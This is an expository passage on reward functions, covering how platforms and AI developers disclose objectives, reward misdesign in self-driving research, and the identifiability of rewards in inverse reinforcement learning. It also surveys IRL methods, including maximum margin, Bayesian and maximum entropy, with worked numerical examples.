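This kind of disclosure also misses objectives that a system acquires in training. The company behind the earlier video feed could describe its parameters truthfully without mentioning outrage, because no engineer entered it as one. Someone would have to study the rankings to find that objective.

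Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes what a company can disclose from what researchers have to investigate. Platforms could publish how they configure their systems, including the signals they use and how they define engagement, without releasing any code. They generally can't release the trained models, because these contain patterns from users' private behaviour. Even with both, researchers would need experiments to understand the feedback between users and the algorithm, since users respond to what they are shown and the algorithm learns from their responses.

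### Rewards in self-driving research

In academic reinforcement learning, researchers usually publish a reward function because it is part of the method. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Bradley Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that train simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning. They rewrote the reported rewards in a standard format and devised eight checks for common errors, but some papers gave too little information to apply the checks.

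A reader needs the discount factor, the length of each time step and the conditions that end an episode, as well as the reward formula. If a crash ends the episode, for instance, a car that loses points at every step may do better by crashing early than by driving on.

One of the checks concerns risk. Suppose a car receives +1 for completing a trip, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes on a fraction p of its trips, its average reward per trip is (1 − p) − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 1/11. A car that crashes on one trip in twelve therefore earns a higher average reward than one that stays parked. Few designers would endorse that trade-off, but +1 and −10 look reasonable to someone who hasn't done the calculation.

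Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the reward functions they could check. A published reward function can fail to state the intended objective even when its designers don't mean to hide anything. The papers they reviewed describe research systems, so the review doesn't measure how often companies with self-driving cars on public roads disclose their reward functions.

### When nobody wrote a reward

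The training signal in behaviour cloning measures only how closely the system matches its demonstrators, so publishing it would not reveal why they acted as they did. The first stage of training a language model is similar, because "predict the next token" does not describe what the people who wrote the text were trying to achieve.

A system's rules can be fully public while its objective is unstated. Suppose a lender publishes its only rule, which is to refuse any applicant whose chance of default is above 10%. If a repaid loan earns the lender G and a default costs it L, then a loan to someone with default probability p earns (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is zero at p = 0.1 when L = 9G, so the rule makes sense for a lender that considers a default nine times as bad as a repaid loan is good. The lender may have calculated that ratio, or a manager may have chosen 10% because it is a round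 number. In the second case, no document contains the figure of nine, and an observer can obtain it only by assuming that the rule is optimal.

Human decision-makers also leave their objectives unstated. A judge deciding on bail may explain each decision at length without ever saying how many unnecessary detentions would be as bad as one avoidable crime, and may not have settled on a number.

A single product can combine written and unwritten parts. Someone wrote the formula for X's weighted sum, but its probabilities come from a neural network that replaced every feature engineers had designed by hand. Thickstun told Engadget that decisions are moving out of public view and beyond the understanding of "even the internal engineers". To understand the network, the company may have to study its behaviour much as an outsider would.

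### Reasons for secrecy

Companies give several reasons for withholding information about their systems, and some justify withholding objectives better than others. For feeds, the main concern is gaming. If a reply counts as much as 27 reposts, people will write posts that provoke replies, and the feed will fill with bait. After X released its code in 2026, users immediately circulated advice on how to go viral, and one post drew more than 350,000 views. Thickstun said the published code could not support these conclusions. This suggests that withholding the weights made gaming harder, but users who received the bad advice were no better informed about the feed.

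In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan replied that platforms can detect gaming and make their ranking more resistant to it, so in principle the risk doesn't justify secrecy. He acknowledged that this would be hard for Twitter, which had lost many of its engineers. X's case is also weaker because the company had already published its weights once. Privacy is a good reason to withhold a model trained on users' behaviour, but a list of 15 weights contains no personal data.

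AI developers more often cite competition. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators in the Transparency Index to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. In its report on Stanford CRFM's site, Google declined to publish how much computing power it used, explaining that competitors or attackers could combine that figure with other facts to work out its approach. A reward model could reveal much more than that figure. It is built from many paid human judgements, and a rival could use it to train a competing product.

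IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources and methods used to build its model, which is evidence that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to other businesses, though one company declined to take part in the Index on the grounds that such transparency is inappropriate for firms that do. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, so its example is weak evidence of what a company would lose by disclosing the training methods of a far more expensive model.

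The competition argument is also weaker for some kinds of information than for others. A developer could describe what its graders reward, and which goal takes priority when two conflict, without releasing the reward model. A rival would need much more than that to copy the product, even though the description would go beyond what Google disclosed to earn its point.

### Reward Reports

Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed a format for such disclosures in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. In a Reward Report, developers record what a system is optimising for, the design choices and assumptions behind that objective, and how these change after deployment. Documentation for AI models often describes a model as it was at release. Gilbert and colleagues wanted developers to keep updating the report, because a system that learns from its users can change their behaviour and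 then learn from the changed behaviour. They wrote sample reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing system MuZero, a film recommender and a traffic-control project.

For the video feed, such a report would record the intended objective, the training reward and the designers' assumption that satisfaction would rise with minutes watched. The designers would also commit to checking that assumption. If a later survey found that viewers regretted much of what they had watched, the engineers would add the result to the report, along with any changes they made in response. An auditor could then compare the feed's rankings with the intended objective and the training reward, but would still have to infer the extra weight given to outrage unless the engineers had already found it.

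## Why behaviour fits many reward functions

Even knowing what an agent would do in every state is not enough to determine its reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions are consistent with the behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, so the reward function R is a list with one number per state.

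Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy π, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Let P_a be the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The agent collects the present state's reward whatever it does, so an action matters only through the next state. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when its next states are worth at least as much, on average, as those of any other action:

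(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality must hold in every row, that is, in every state.

Suppose a cat can be in the hall or the kitchen, and can stay or change rooms. It always goes to the kitchen and stays there. For this cat the condition reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall), so an observer who knows everything about its behaviour learns only that inequality. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall fit, and so do 100 and 99.

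Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit. If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero, and the condition holds for every policy in every environment. A cat with no preferences has no reason to leave the kitchen. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that further experiments can't rule this out, because an indifferent agent may do anything, including what an agent with preferences would do. They therefore require a method to recover the reward only when it isn't constant.

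### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the agent can't affect the number of steps. If the agent can delay the end of a task, a bonus for every step would give it a reason to do so.

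*Potential shaping* can make a reward function look very different. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) use a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses that state's full potential when it leaves.

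Suppose an agent can move from start to middle to goal. The step to the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and γ = 0.9. The agent may also wait in the middle or step back to the start. Let Φ(middle) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping adds | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
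| Wait in the middle | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

Going straight to the goal returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the shaped one. An agent with the shaped reward behaves exactly like one that cares only about reaching the goal, even though someone who read its rewards as likes and dislikes would conclude that it loves the middle and hates the goal.

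On every path, the agent gains a shaping reward on entering each state and loses the same amount, after discounting, one step later, so only −Φ of the first state remains, provided Φ is zero wherever the task ends. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount and does not change the policies' ranking.

Engineers use shaping to guide a learning agent with extra rewards along the way, but extra rewards of any other form can mislead it. Suppose an engineer gives a reward of 4.5 for each arrival in the middle and no penalty for leaving. An agent that steps back and forth between start and middle forever earns 4.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, while going to the goal earns only 5.4. With proper shaping, the step back earns −5, so the round trip earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses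 that don't come from a potential. They also proved that, apart from scaling, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing more is known about the environment.

When the transition probabilities are known, the rewards for an action's different outcomes can also change without affecting behaviour, as long as their average stays the same. This is because an agent choosing an action can respond only to the average reward that the action brings. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this change *S′-redistribution* in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

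Suppose the traveller who finds the motorway clear three mornings in four also gets a bonus worth 10 minutes when it is clear and a penalty worth 30 minutes when it is jammed. The average change is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0, so this traveller chooses the same road as one who cares only about journey time. The reward for a transition that never happens can also take any value without affecting behaviour.

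### Optimal and noisy agents

The extent of this ambiguity depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate worked it out exactly for the three models most common in IRL.

An optimal agent leaves the most open. The observer can pick any number ψ(s) as the value of each state, and then choose any rewards that satisfy

E[ r(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] = ψ(s) if a is one of the agent's best actions in s, and < ψ(s) otherwise.

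These are all the rewards with the same best actions as the true one. The other actions can be worse by any amount, so the observer learns nothing about how bad a mistake would be. For example, suppose a commuter takes the motorway and leaves it for the side streets when there is a jam. If only minutes count, sitting out every jam has an average reward of −30 and the river road −32. If sitting in a jam feels to this commuter like 100 minutes instead of 60, sitting out every jam averages −40 and becomes the worst of the three policies. The commuter never sits out a jam in either case, so the observed behaviour is the same.

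A reward inferred from an optimal agent is therefore enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but usually not to decide which of two imperfect policies is worse. Even finding the best policy requires the agent to show every optimal action. If two routes are equally good and the commuter always takes one, an observer may wrongly infer that the other is worse.

A noisy agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward than an optimal agent's does, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. A Boltzmann-rational agent with zero reward would pick all actions equally often, so zero reward can't explain one that prefers some actions. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the zero-reward example has given the wrong impression that rewards can never be identified.

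If the observer knows the noise level σ, only shaping and redistribution remain ambiguous for a Boltzmann-rational agent. In the middle of the path, moving on is worth 1 under the original reward, and waiting one step first is worth 0.9. Under the shaped reward, the two are worth −4 and −4.1. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the gap between values, which is 0.1 in both cases, so shaping doesn't change the agent's choice probabilities. Doubling the reward would double the gap and make the agent choose the better action more often, so the observer can infer the reward's scale. An observer who doesn't know σ can't infer the scale, because strong preferences with a lot of noise produce the same choices as weak preferences with little noise.

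The third model is *maximum causal entropy*. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + σ·H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the agent's choice, which is zero when it always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. This agent takes its own later randomness into account when it evaluates an action, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent evaluates each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, where missing a connection would be a serious problem. The agent's behaviour again determines the reward function except for shaping and redistribution.

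For both noisy models, every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Any of them can be used to train a new agent there or to calculate a policy's regret. They are less suitable for a biologist who wants to know what an animal values, because the inferred reward may make a step towards the animal's goal look like the goal itself.

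Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the candidates when the agent maximises causal entropy and the reward depends on the state and action:

r(s, a) = σ·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[ v(s′) ]

Here v can be any function of the state, and each choice of v gives one reward that produces the policy π. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to one, and the missing ten are the values v(s). The observer can see how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

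Econometricians reached this conclusion well before it was common knowledge in machine learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

### New dynamics and new discount factors

Rewards that are interchangeable in one environment can make different actions optimal in another. Suppose jams now occur every second morning instead of less often. For the traveller who only counts minutes, the motorway averages 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 minutes, which still beats the river road's 32. For the traveller with the bonus for a clear road and the penalty for a jam, these add the equivalent of 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes, bringing the motorway to 40, so that traveller switches to the river road. An observer could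 not have predicted from the earlier record which of the two would switch.

A much smaller change can have the same effect. A bonus of 200 minutes and a penalty of 600 also cancel out when the chance of a jam is 25%. If that chance rises to 26%, they add 0.74 × 200 − 0.26 × 600 = −8 minutes. The motorway's average falls to −33.2, and the traveller takes the river road. More generally, Skalse and Abate proved for all three behavioural models that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly leads to the wrong policy under the new probabilities.

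They proved the same for a change of discount factor, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes. For example, suppose an engineer infers the shaped reward on the path to the goal from an agent with γ = 0.9 and gives it to a robot that plans with γ = 0.5. In the middle, the last step has a reward of −4, whereas waiting forever has a reward of −0.5 per step, for a discounted total of −0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = −1. The robot therefore waits and never reaches the goal, although it would have gone there at once under the original reward.

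These theorems describe the worst case. Few people value a clear road at 200 minutes, so an observer may reasonably rule such rewards out. Transfer can also succeed in practice, as it did for Fu, Luo and Levine's simulated ant with two disabled legs. But such success depends on assumptions about which rewards are plausible, and an observer can't confirm those assumptions from the original behaviour.

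### Observing several environments

An observer who saw the traveller again after jams became more common could discard every reward function that predicted the wrong road. Amin and Singh describe a similar case in a maze, where an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find square y rewarding, but less so, and pass through y only when it lies on a shortest path. An observer can tell these explanations apart by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y is rewarding, and the distances limit how rewarding it can be compared with x.

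They also showed how much an experimenter could learn this way if able to set any transition probabilities. Their theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state, that the agent is always optimal, and that the experimenter sees the agent's whole policy in each experiment. First, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in a state or switch to its partner, which shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each experiment halves the list of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst.

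In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst (0) to best (1). The experimenter can search for the point of indifference in all the states at once, halving the range of α with each experiment. The number of experiments therefore grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. About twenty experiments are enough for 100 states and an error of 0.01. Only the zero point and the unit of the reward scale remain arbitrary.

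Amin and Singh call such power over an agent's world unrealistic. They propose that an experimenter with a limited choice of environments should always pick the one that guarantees the largest cut in the volume of reward functions still possible. This rule comes within ε of the best guarantee possible with n experiments after at most n·ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume. They tested their approach on mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings had an error of more than 5 on its worst square.

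Observing noisy agents in two environments can be enough to recover their reward up to an added constant. This result, a theorem of Cao and colleagues, applies to two agents that maximise causal entropy with the same reward. The observer must know both policies exactly, as well as σ, the transition probabilities and the discount factors. The environments must also be *value-distinguishing*, so that shaping with one non-constant potential in the first never changes the reward in exactly the same way as shaping with another in the second. The observer could not detect such a change in either environment, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

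The second environment may differ from the first only in how patient the agent is. Under the shaped reward, an impatient agent would mostly linger in the middle of the path to the goal, so an observer who sees it regularly walk on can reject that reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers this case separately and also gives results for two and three environments.

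These requirements are hard to meet outside a laboratory. The observer must find two agents that want the same thing and must know how patient each one is, but people who differ in patience may well also want different things. Cao and colleagues add that if the two environments are nearly indistinguishable in this sense, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

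Predicting behaviour in other environments doesn't always require fully identifying the reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that this transfer is guaranteed if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

### Deadlines

Kim and colleagues found conditions under which a single environment is enough. They assume a maximum-entropy agent that plans up to a known deadline, with a reward that doesn't change over time. On the last step no future rewards remain, so the agent's choices reflect only immediate rewards. Its choices one step earlier also reflect the rewards it can collect on the last step, and the same pattern continues back to the first step.

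Their theorem also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, that the agent starts from a known state, and that it can eventually get from any state and action to any other. With a distant enough deadline, the observer can then recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the possible moves are *aperiodic*, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every round trip.

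A token that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard on every turn fails this test, because every round trip takes an even number of moves. Adding c to the reward of every white square and subtracting c/γ from every black one has no effect on the player's choices, because the token alternates between the colours whatever the player does. If the token may also stay put, the player can choose how long to spend on each colour, and the change becomes detectable. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist studying a mouse in a maze to let the mouse stand still.

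This method can fail when transitions are random. In one of their examples, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, so an observer can't discover that one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions in which the agent has enough control, which requires at least as many independent actions in each state as there are possible next states. They also assume that the observer knows the reward for the final state.

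### Restricting the reward

An observer can also narrow the set of candidates by restricting the form of the reward, commonly by assuming that it depends only on the current state. This excludes most shaping, because γΦ(s′) usually differs between two actions that lead to different states.

Under this assumption, Cao and colleagues show when the observer can recover the reward of a causal-entropy agent with no deadline, again up to a constant. Either every action must have only one possible outcome, or the agent must have the degree of control just described. All the states must also be linked. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The chessboard fails again, since white squares link only to white squares and black to black. Cao and colleagues present this as a clarification of the condition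 behind the method of Fu, Luo and Levine, who didn't state the role of actions precisely.

The assumption that the reward depends only on the state has the advantage of being testable against the data. A recorded policy usually gives more equations than a state-only reward has unknowns, so if the equations have no solution, the observer knows that the reward depends on more than the state.

Economists often set the reward of one reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, this gives exactly one equation for each unknown v(s). Any behaviour therefore fits exactly one reward function, so behaviour can't contradict the assumption. If the reference action is staying at home and a commuter enjoys it more on rainy days, the method will wrongly record a dislike of travelling in the rain.

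*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. On the path to the goal, this assumption selects the original reward, which has one non-zero entry, over the shaped reward, which has four. It would select the same reward even if the agent really did value the middle and dislike the goal.

Even in the original environment, other kinds of evidence can distinguish between reward functions that fit the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives a general account of how combining sources of data reduces ambiguity. For example, an agent on the path never chooses where it begins, but an observer could ask where it would prefer to begin. Under the original reward, beginning in the middle is worth 1 and beginning at the start is worth 0.9, so the agent would choose the middle.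 Under the shaped reward, the middle is worth −4 and the start is still worth 0.9, so it would choose the start.

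## Methods that choose a reward from demonstrations

Every IRL method needs a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit a record of behaviour, and the main methods differ in this rule. The choice of rule matters even in a simple case where a driver has three routes to work and an observer has counted how often the driver takes each one.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Share of mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
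| A | 20 | $5 | 60% |
| B | 30 | none | 30% |
| C | 35 | $2 | 10% |

The observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of minutes and dollars, and wants to infer the two weights. Route C is slower and more expensive than B, so a driver who dislikes delays and tolls, and always chooses the best route, would never take C.

### Maximum margin and apprenticeship learning

One rule is to choose the reward under which the demonstrator beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng used it in 2004 for *apprenticeship learning*, where the aim is to perform a task as well as an expert does. They assume a reward of the form w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists k features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w holds their weights. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of those features:

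μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The policy's expected return is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations μ_E:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximise the smallest gap w·(μ_E − μ(π)) between the expert and the policies found so far.
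3. If that gap is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for w, add the resulting policy to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, one can mix the policies by picking one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the mixture as close as possible to μ_E.

The driver averages 24.5 minutes and $3.20 a trip. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of always taking B, which averages 30 minutes and no toll. The driver spends 5.5 minutes less and $3.20 more, so the first weights are proportional to −5.5 per minute and +3.2 per dollar, as if the driver enjoyed paying tolls. Route A is best under those weights. The next weights are positive for both minutes and dollars, which makes C the best route. A mixture of 60% A, 30% B and 10% C matches the driver's averages exactly, so the algorithm stops. It has reproduced the driver's behaviour, but neither of its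 rewards describes someone who wants a quick, cheap journey.

Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. They guarantee only that a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's earns a return within ε of the expert's, for any true reward weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

Most of the algorithm's computation goes into solving the forward problem in every round. The algorithm also needs enough demonstrations to estimate μ_E, and Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for it to succeed with probability 1 − δ. For 15 features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and an ε of one tenth of the largest possible return, this is about 19,000 demonstrations. In practice, Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles in a driving simulator with 15 features, and the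 algorithm learned to imitate every style.

Two of the styles produced collisions equally often. In the first, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. In the second, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. The weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first and 0.009 for the second, which fits the first driver wanting to crash and the second not caring. Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make sense but that their theory gives no guarantees about them. They also chose the final policies by inspection.

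Margin methods work worst when demonstrators are imperfect. In 2006 Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich developed *maximum margin planning*, which needs little computation because it fits a reward using only an ordinary planner, such as a shortest-route algorithm. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that it works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. The three routes are an example, since they are all optimal only if both weights are zero.

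### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidates and give each a probability. The observer starts with a *prior*, which states how plausible each reward function is before seeing any behaviour, and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Each P(a | s, R) is a Boltzmann probability based on the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally under R. The demonstrator can therefore make mistakes, and the observer needs to see only some of their choices, not the whole policy.

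Suppose the observer thinks that σ is $5 and that the driver is equally likely to value time at $0.25 or $1 a minute. At $0.25 a minute, the total costs of A, B and C are $10, $7.50 and $10.75, and the probability that the driver takes A is 28%. At $1 a minute, the costs are $25, $30 and $37, and the probability is 69%. After one morning on A, the probability that the driver values time at $1 a minute rises from 50% to 0.69/(0.69 + 0.28), or 71%. If the driver also takes A on the next two mornings, this probability reaches 93%. If the driver instead takes B on the second morning, it falls to 56%.

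The prior can express what the observer knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero for tasks where most states probably don't matter, and one that favours extreme values for tasks where a few states are goals. For adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, because a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

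An observer who needs a single reward can average the candidates, weighting each by its probability. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for this average reward also has the lowest expected regret. This holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over the candidates equals its return under the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir advise against taking the most probable reward, because the distribution often has several separate peaks and the highest may be unrepresentative.

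Other methods can be seen as choosing the reward with the highest posterior probability under some prior. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's original algorithm does this with a prior that favours rewards near zero, provided that the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended this interpretation to most of the earlier algorithms.

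Calculating the probabilities takes a lot of computation. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps from one reward function to another. It always accepts a step to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one, so over time it visits each reward in proportion to its probability. To save work, it updates the optimal policy only when a step makes some other action better. In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect demonstrators, the average of the rewards it visited was much closer to the true reward than the one Ng and Russell's algorithm chose. A later method, ValueWalk, explores the values of actions and computes the rewards from them, which is easier than the reverse. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares it with PolicyWalk and with a faster approximate method.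 Researchers have since applied Bayesian IRL to language models.

No amount of computation removes the dependence on the prior. If two reward functions predict the same behaviour, every observation multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the prior.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues match the demonstrator's average features, as Abbeel and Ng do. Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same averages, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the averages require. Under this rule, when each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path depends on its total reward:

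P(path) = exp( θ·f ) / Z

Here f adds up the features along the path, θ holds the weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing one path's probability by another's removes Z, so the logarithm of the odds between two routes equals the difference in their rewards. The driver's choices give two equations:

log(0.6/0.3) = 0.693 = −10·θ_minute + 5·θ_dollar

log(0.3/0.1) = 1.099 = −5·θ_minute − 2·θ_dollar

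The solution is θ_minute = −0.153 and θ_dollar = −0.167. The driver therefore dislikes spending either time or money, and values time at 0.153/0.167, or about $0.91 a minute. Under these weights, raising the toll on A from $5 to $8 would lower A's reward by 3 × 0.167 = 0.5 and reduce its share from 60% to 48%.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. The first is that the reward includes only minutes and tolls. If A also had the best scenery, the scenery's appeal would show up as a higher value of time. The second is that the driver knows how long each route takes. The third is that the shares describe one person whose choices vary. They could equally come from a crowd in which 60% of people always take A, 30% always take B and 10% always take C, and those people might react quite differently to a higher toll.

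The example can't test any of these assumptions, because two weights can fit any three shares. If the shares of B and C were swapped, the same equations would give positive weights, implying that the driver enjoys both delays and tolls. The observer would need a fourth route, or a change in the tolls, to test the model's predictions.

The predictions also depend on which routes are listed. Suppose the city builds a second road identical to A. The formula gives the two roads equal weight, so together they get 75% of trips, and B's share falls from 30% to 19%. Real drivers would more likely split A's old share between the two roads. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which the formula predicts that painting half the buses a different colour will draw passengers away from cars.

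A real road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the destination to compute how likely the driver is to make each turn, then forwards from the origin to compute how often the driver would use each road. It compares the predicted features with the recorded ones and increases the weights of features that the predictions underestimate. When each action has only one possible outcome, the algorithm can't get stuck on weights that are only locally optimal. It has to repeat both passes for every adjustment to the weights.

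They tested it on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The network had more than 300,000 road segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type and sharp turns. They fitted each model on 20% of the trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403.

| Model | Trips on which the prediction matched at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|
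| Fastest route | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 53.0% |

Ziebart and colleagues criticise the Boltzmann model that Bayesian IRL uses. In their example, three paths are equally good, and two of them share their first road. The model gives each of the two roads at the first junction a probability of 50%, so the path with its own road gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each. On the way back, the driver reaches the junctions in a different order, and the probabilities change. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third in both directions.

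Their method worked less well when transitions were random. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and their formula weights each action by the average of exp(reward) over its outcomes. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0 for certain or gamble on +5 or −5 with equal chances. The gamble's weight is (e⁵ + e⁻⁵)/2, or about 74, compared with 1 for the certain option. The model therefore predicts that the agent will gamble 74 times out of 75. If the agent is indifferent and gambles half the time, the method will wrongly infer that it dislikes something about gambling. Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart developed later, avoids this problem because its model of the agent does not treat chance outcomes as choices.

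### The same formula in economics

Economists derived the same choice probabilities from the hidden factors that, in their view, explain why the driver's choices vary. In McFadden's model, each route's utility includes one such factor, ε. If these factors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ), the probability that A is best is

∫ e⁻ˣ · exp( −e⁻ˣ · Σⱼ exp(uⱼ − u_A) ) dx = exp(u_A) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

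where uⱼ is the part of route j's utility that the observer can model. This is the maximum entropy formula, often called *softmax*. An economist with the same record would fit the same weights and value the driver's time at the same $0.91 a minute.

Rust's model for sequences of choices, known as *dynamic discrete choice*, adds the expected value of the next state to each option. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set out its equivalence with maximum causal entropy. When σ is 1, both have the same equation for the value of a state:

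V(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] )

With γ = 0 only the present choice matters, and Rust's model reduces to McFadden's.

For the three routes, V is −3.38. In machine learning, this is the driver's average reward, −4.28, plus an entropy bonus of 0.90 for unpredictability. In economics, it is the average utility, including the hidden factors, of the best route each morning, apart from a constant of 0.58.

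### Confidence intervals

A reward estimated from a limited record can be very uncertain. If the driver's shares came from 100 independent mornings, a 95% confidence interval for the weight on a dollar would run from about −0.35 to +0.02. Because that interval includes zero, the observer could not rule out that the driver ignores tolls, and the estimate of $0.91 a minute would be unreliable. With 1,000 mornings and the same shares, the interval for the value of time would run from about $0.71 to $1.12 a minute.

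Confidence intervals are easy to calculate for a reward with two weights. Economists have long had such intervals for models with a fixed, fairly simple reward formula, but van der Laan and colleagues note that more flexible IRL methods generally lack valid ones. They provide intervals that are valid when the observer estimates behaviour and transitions with flexible machine-learning methods.

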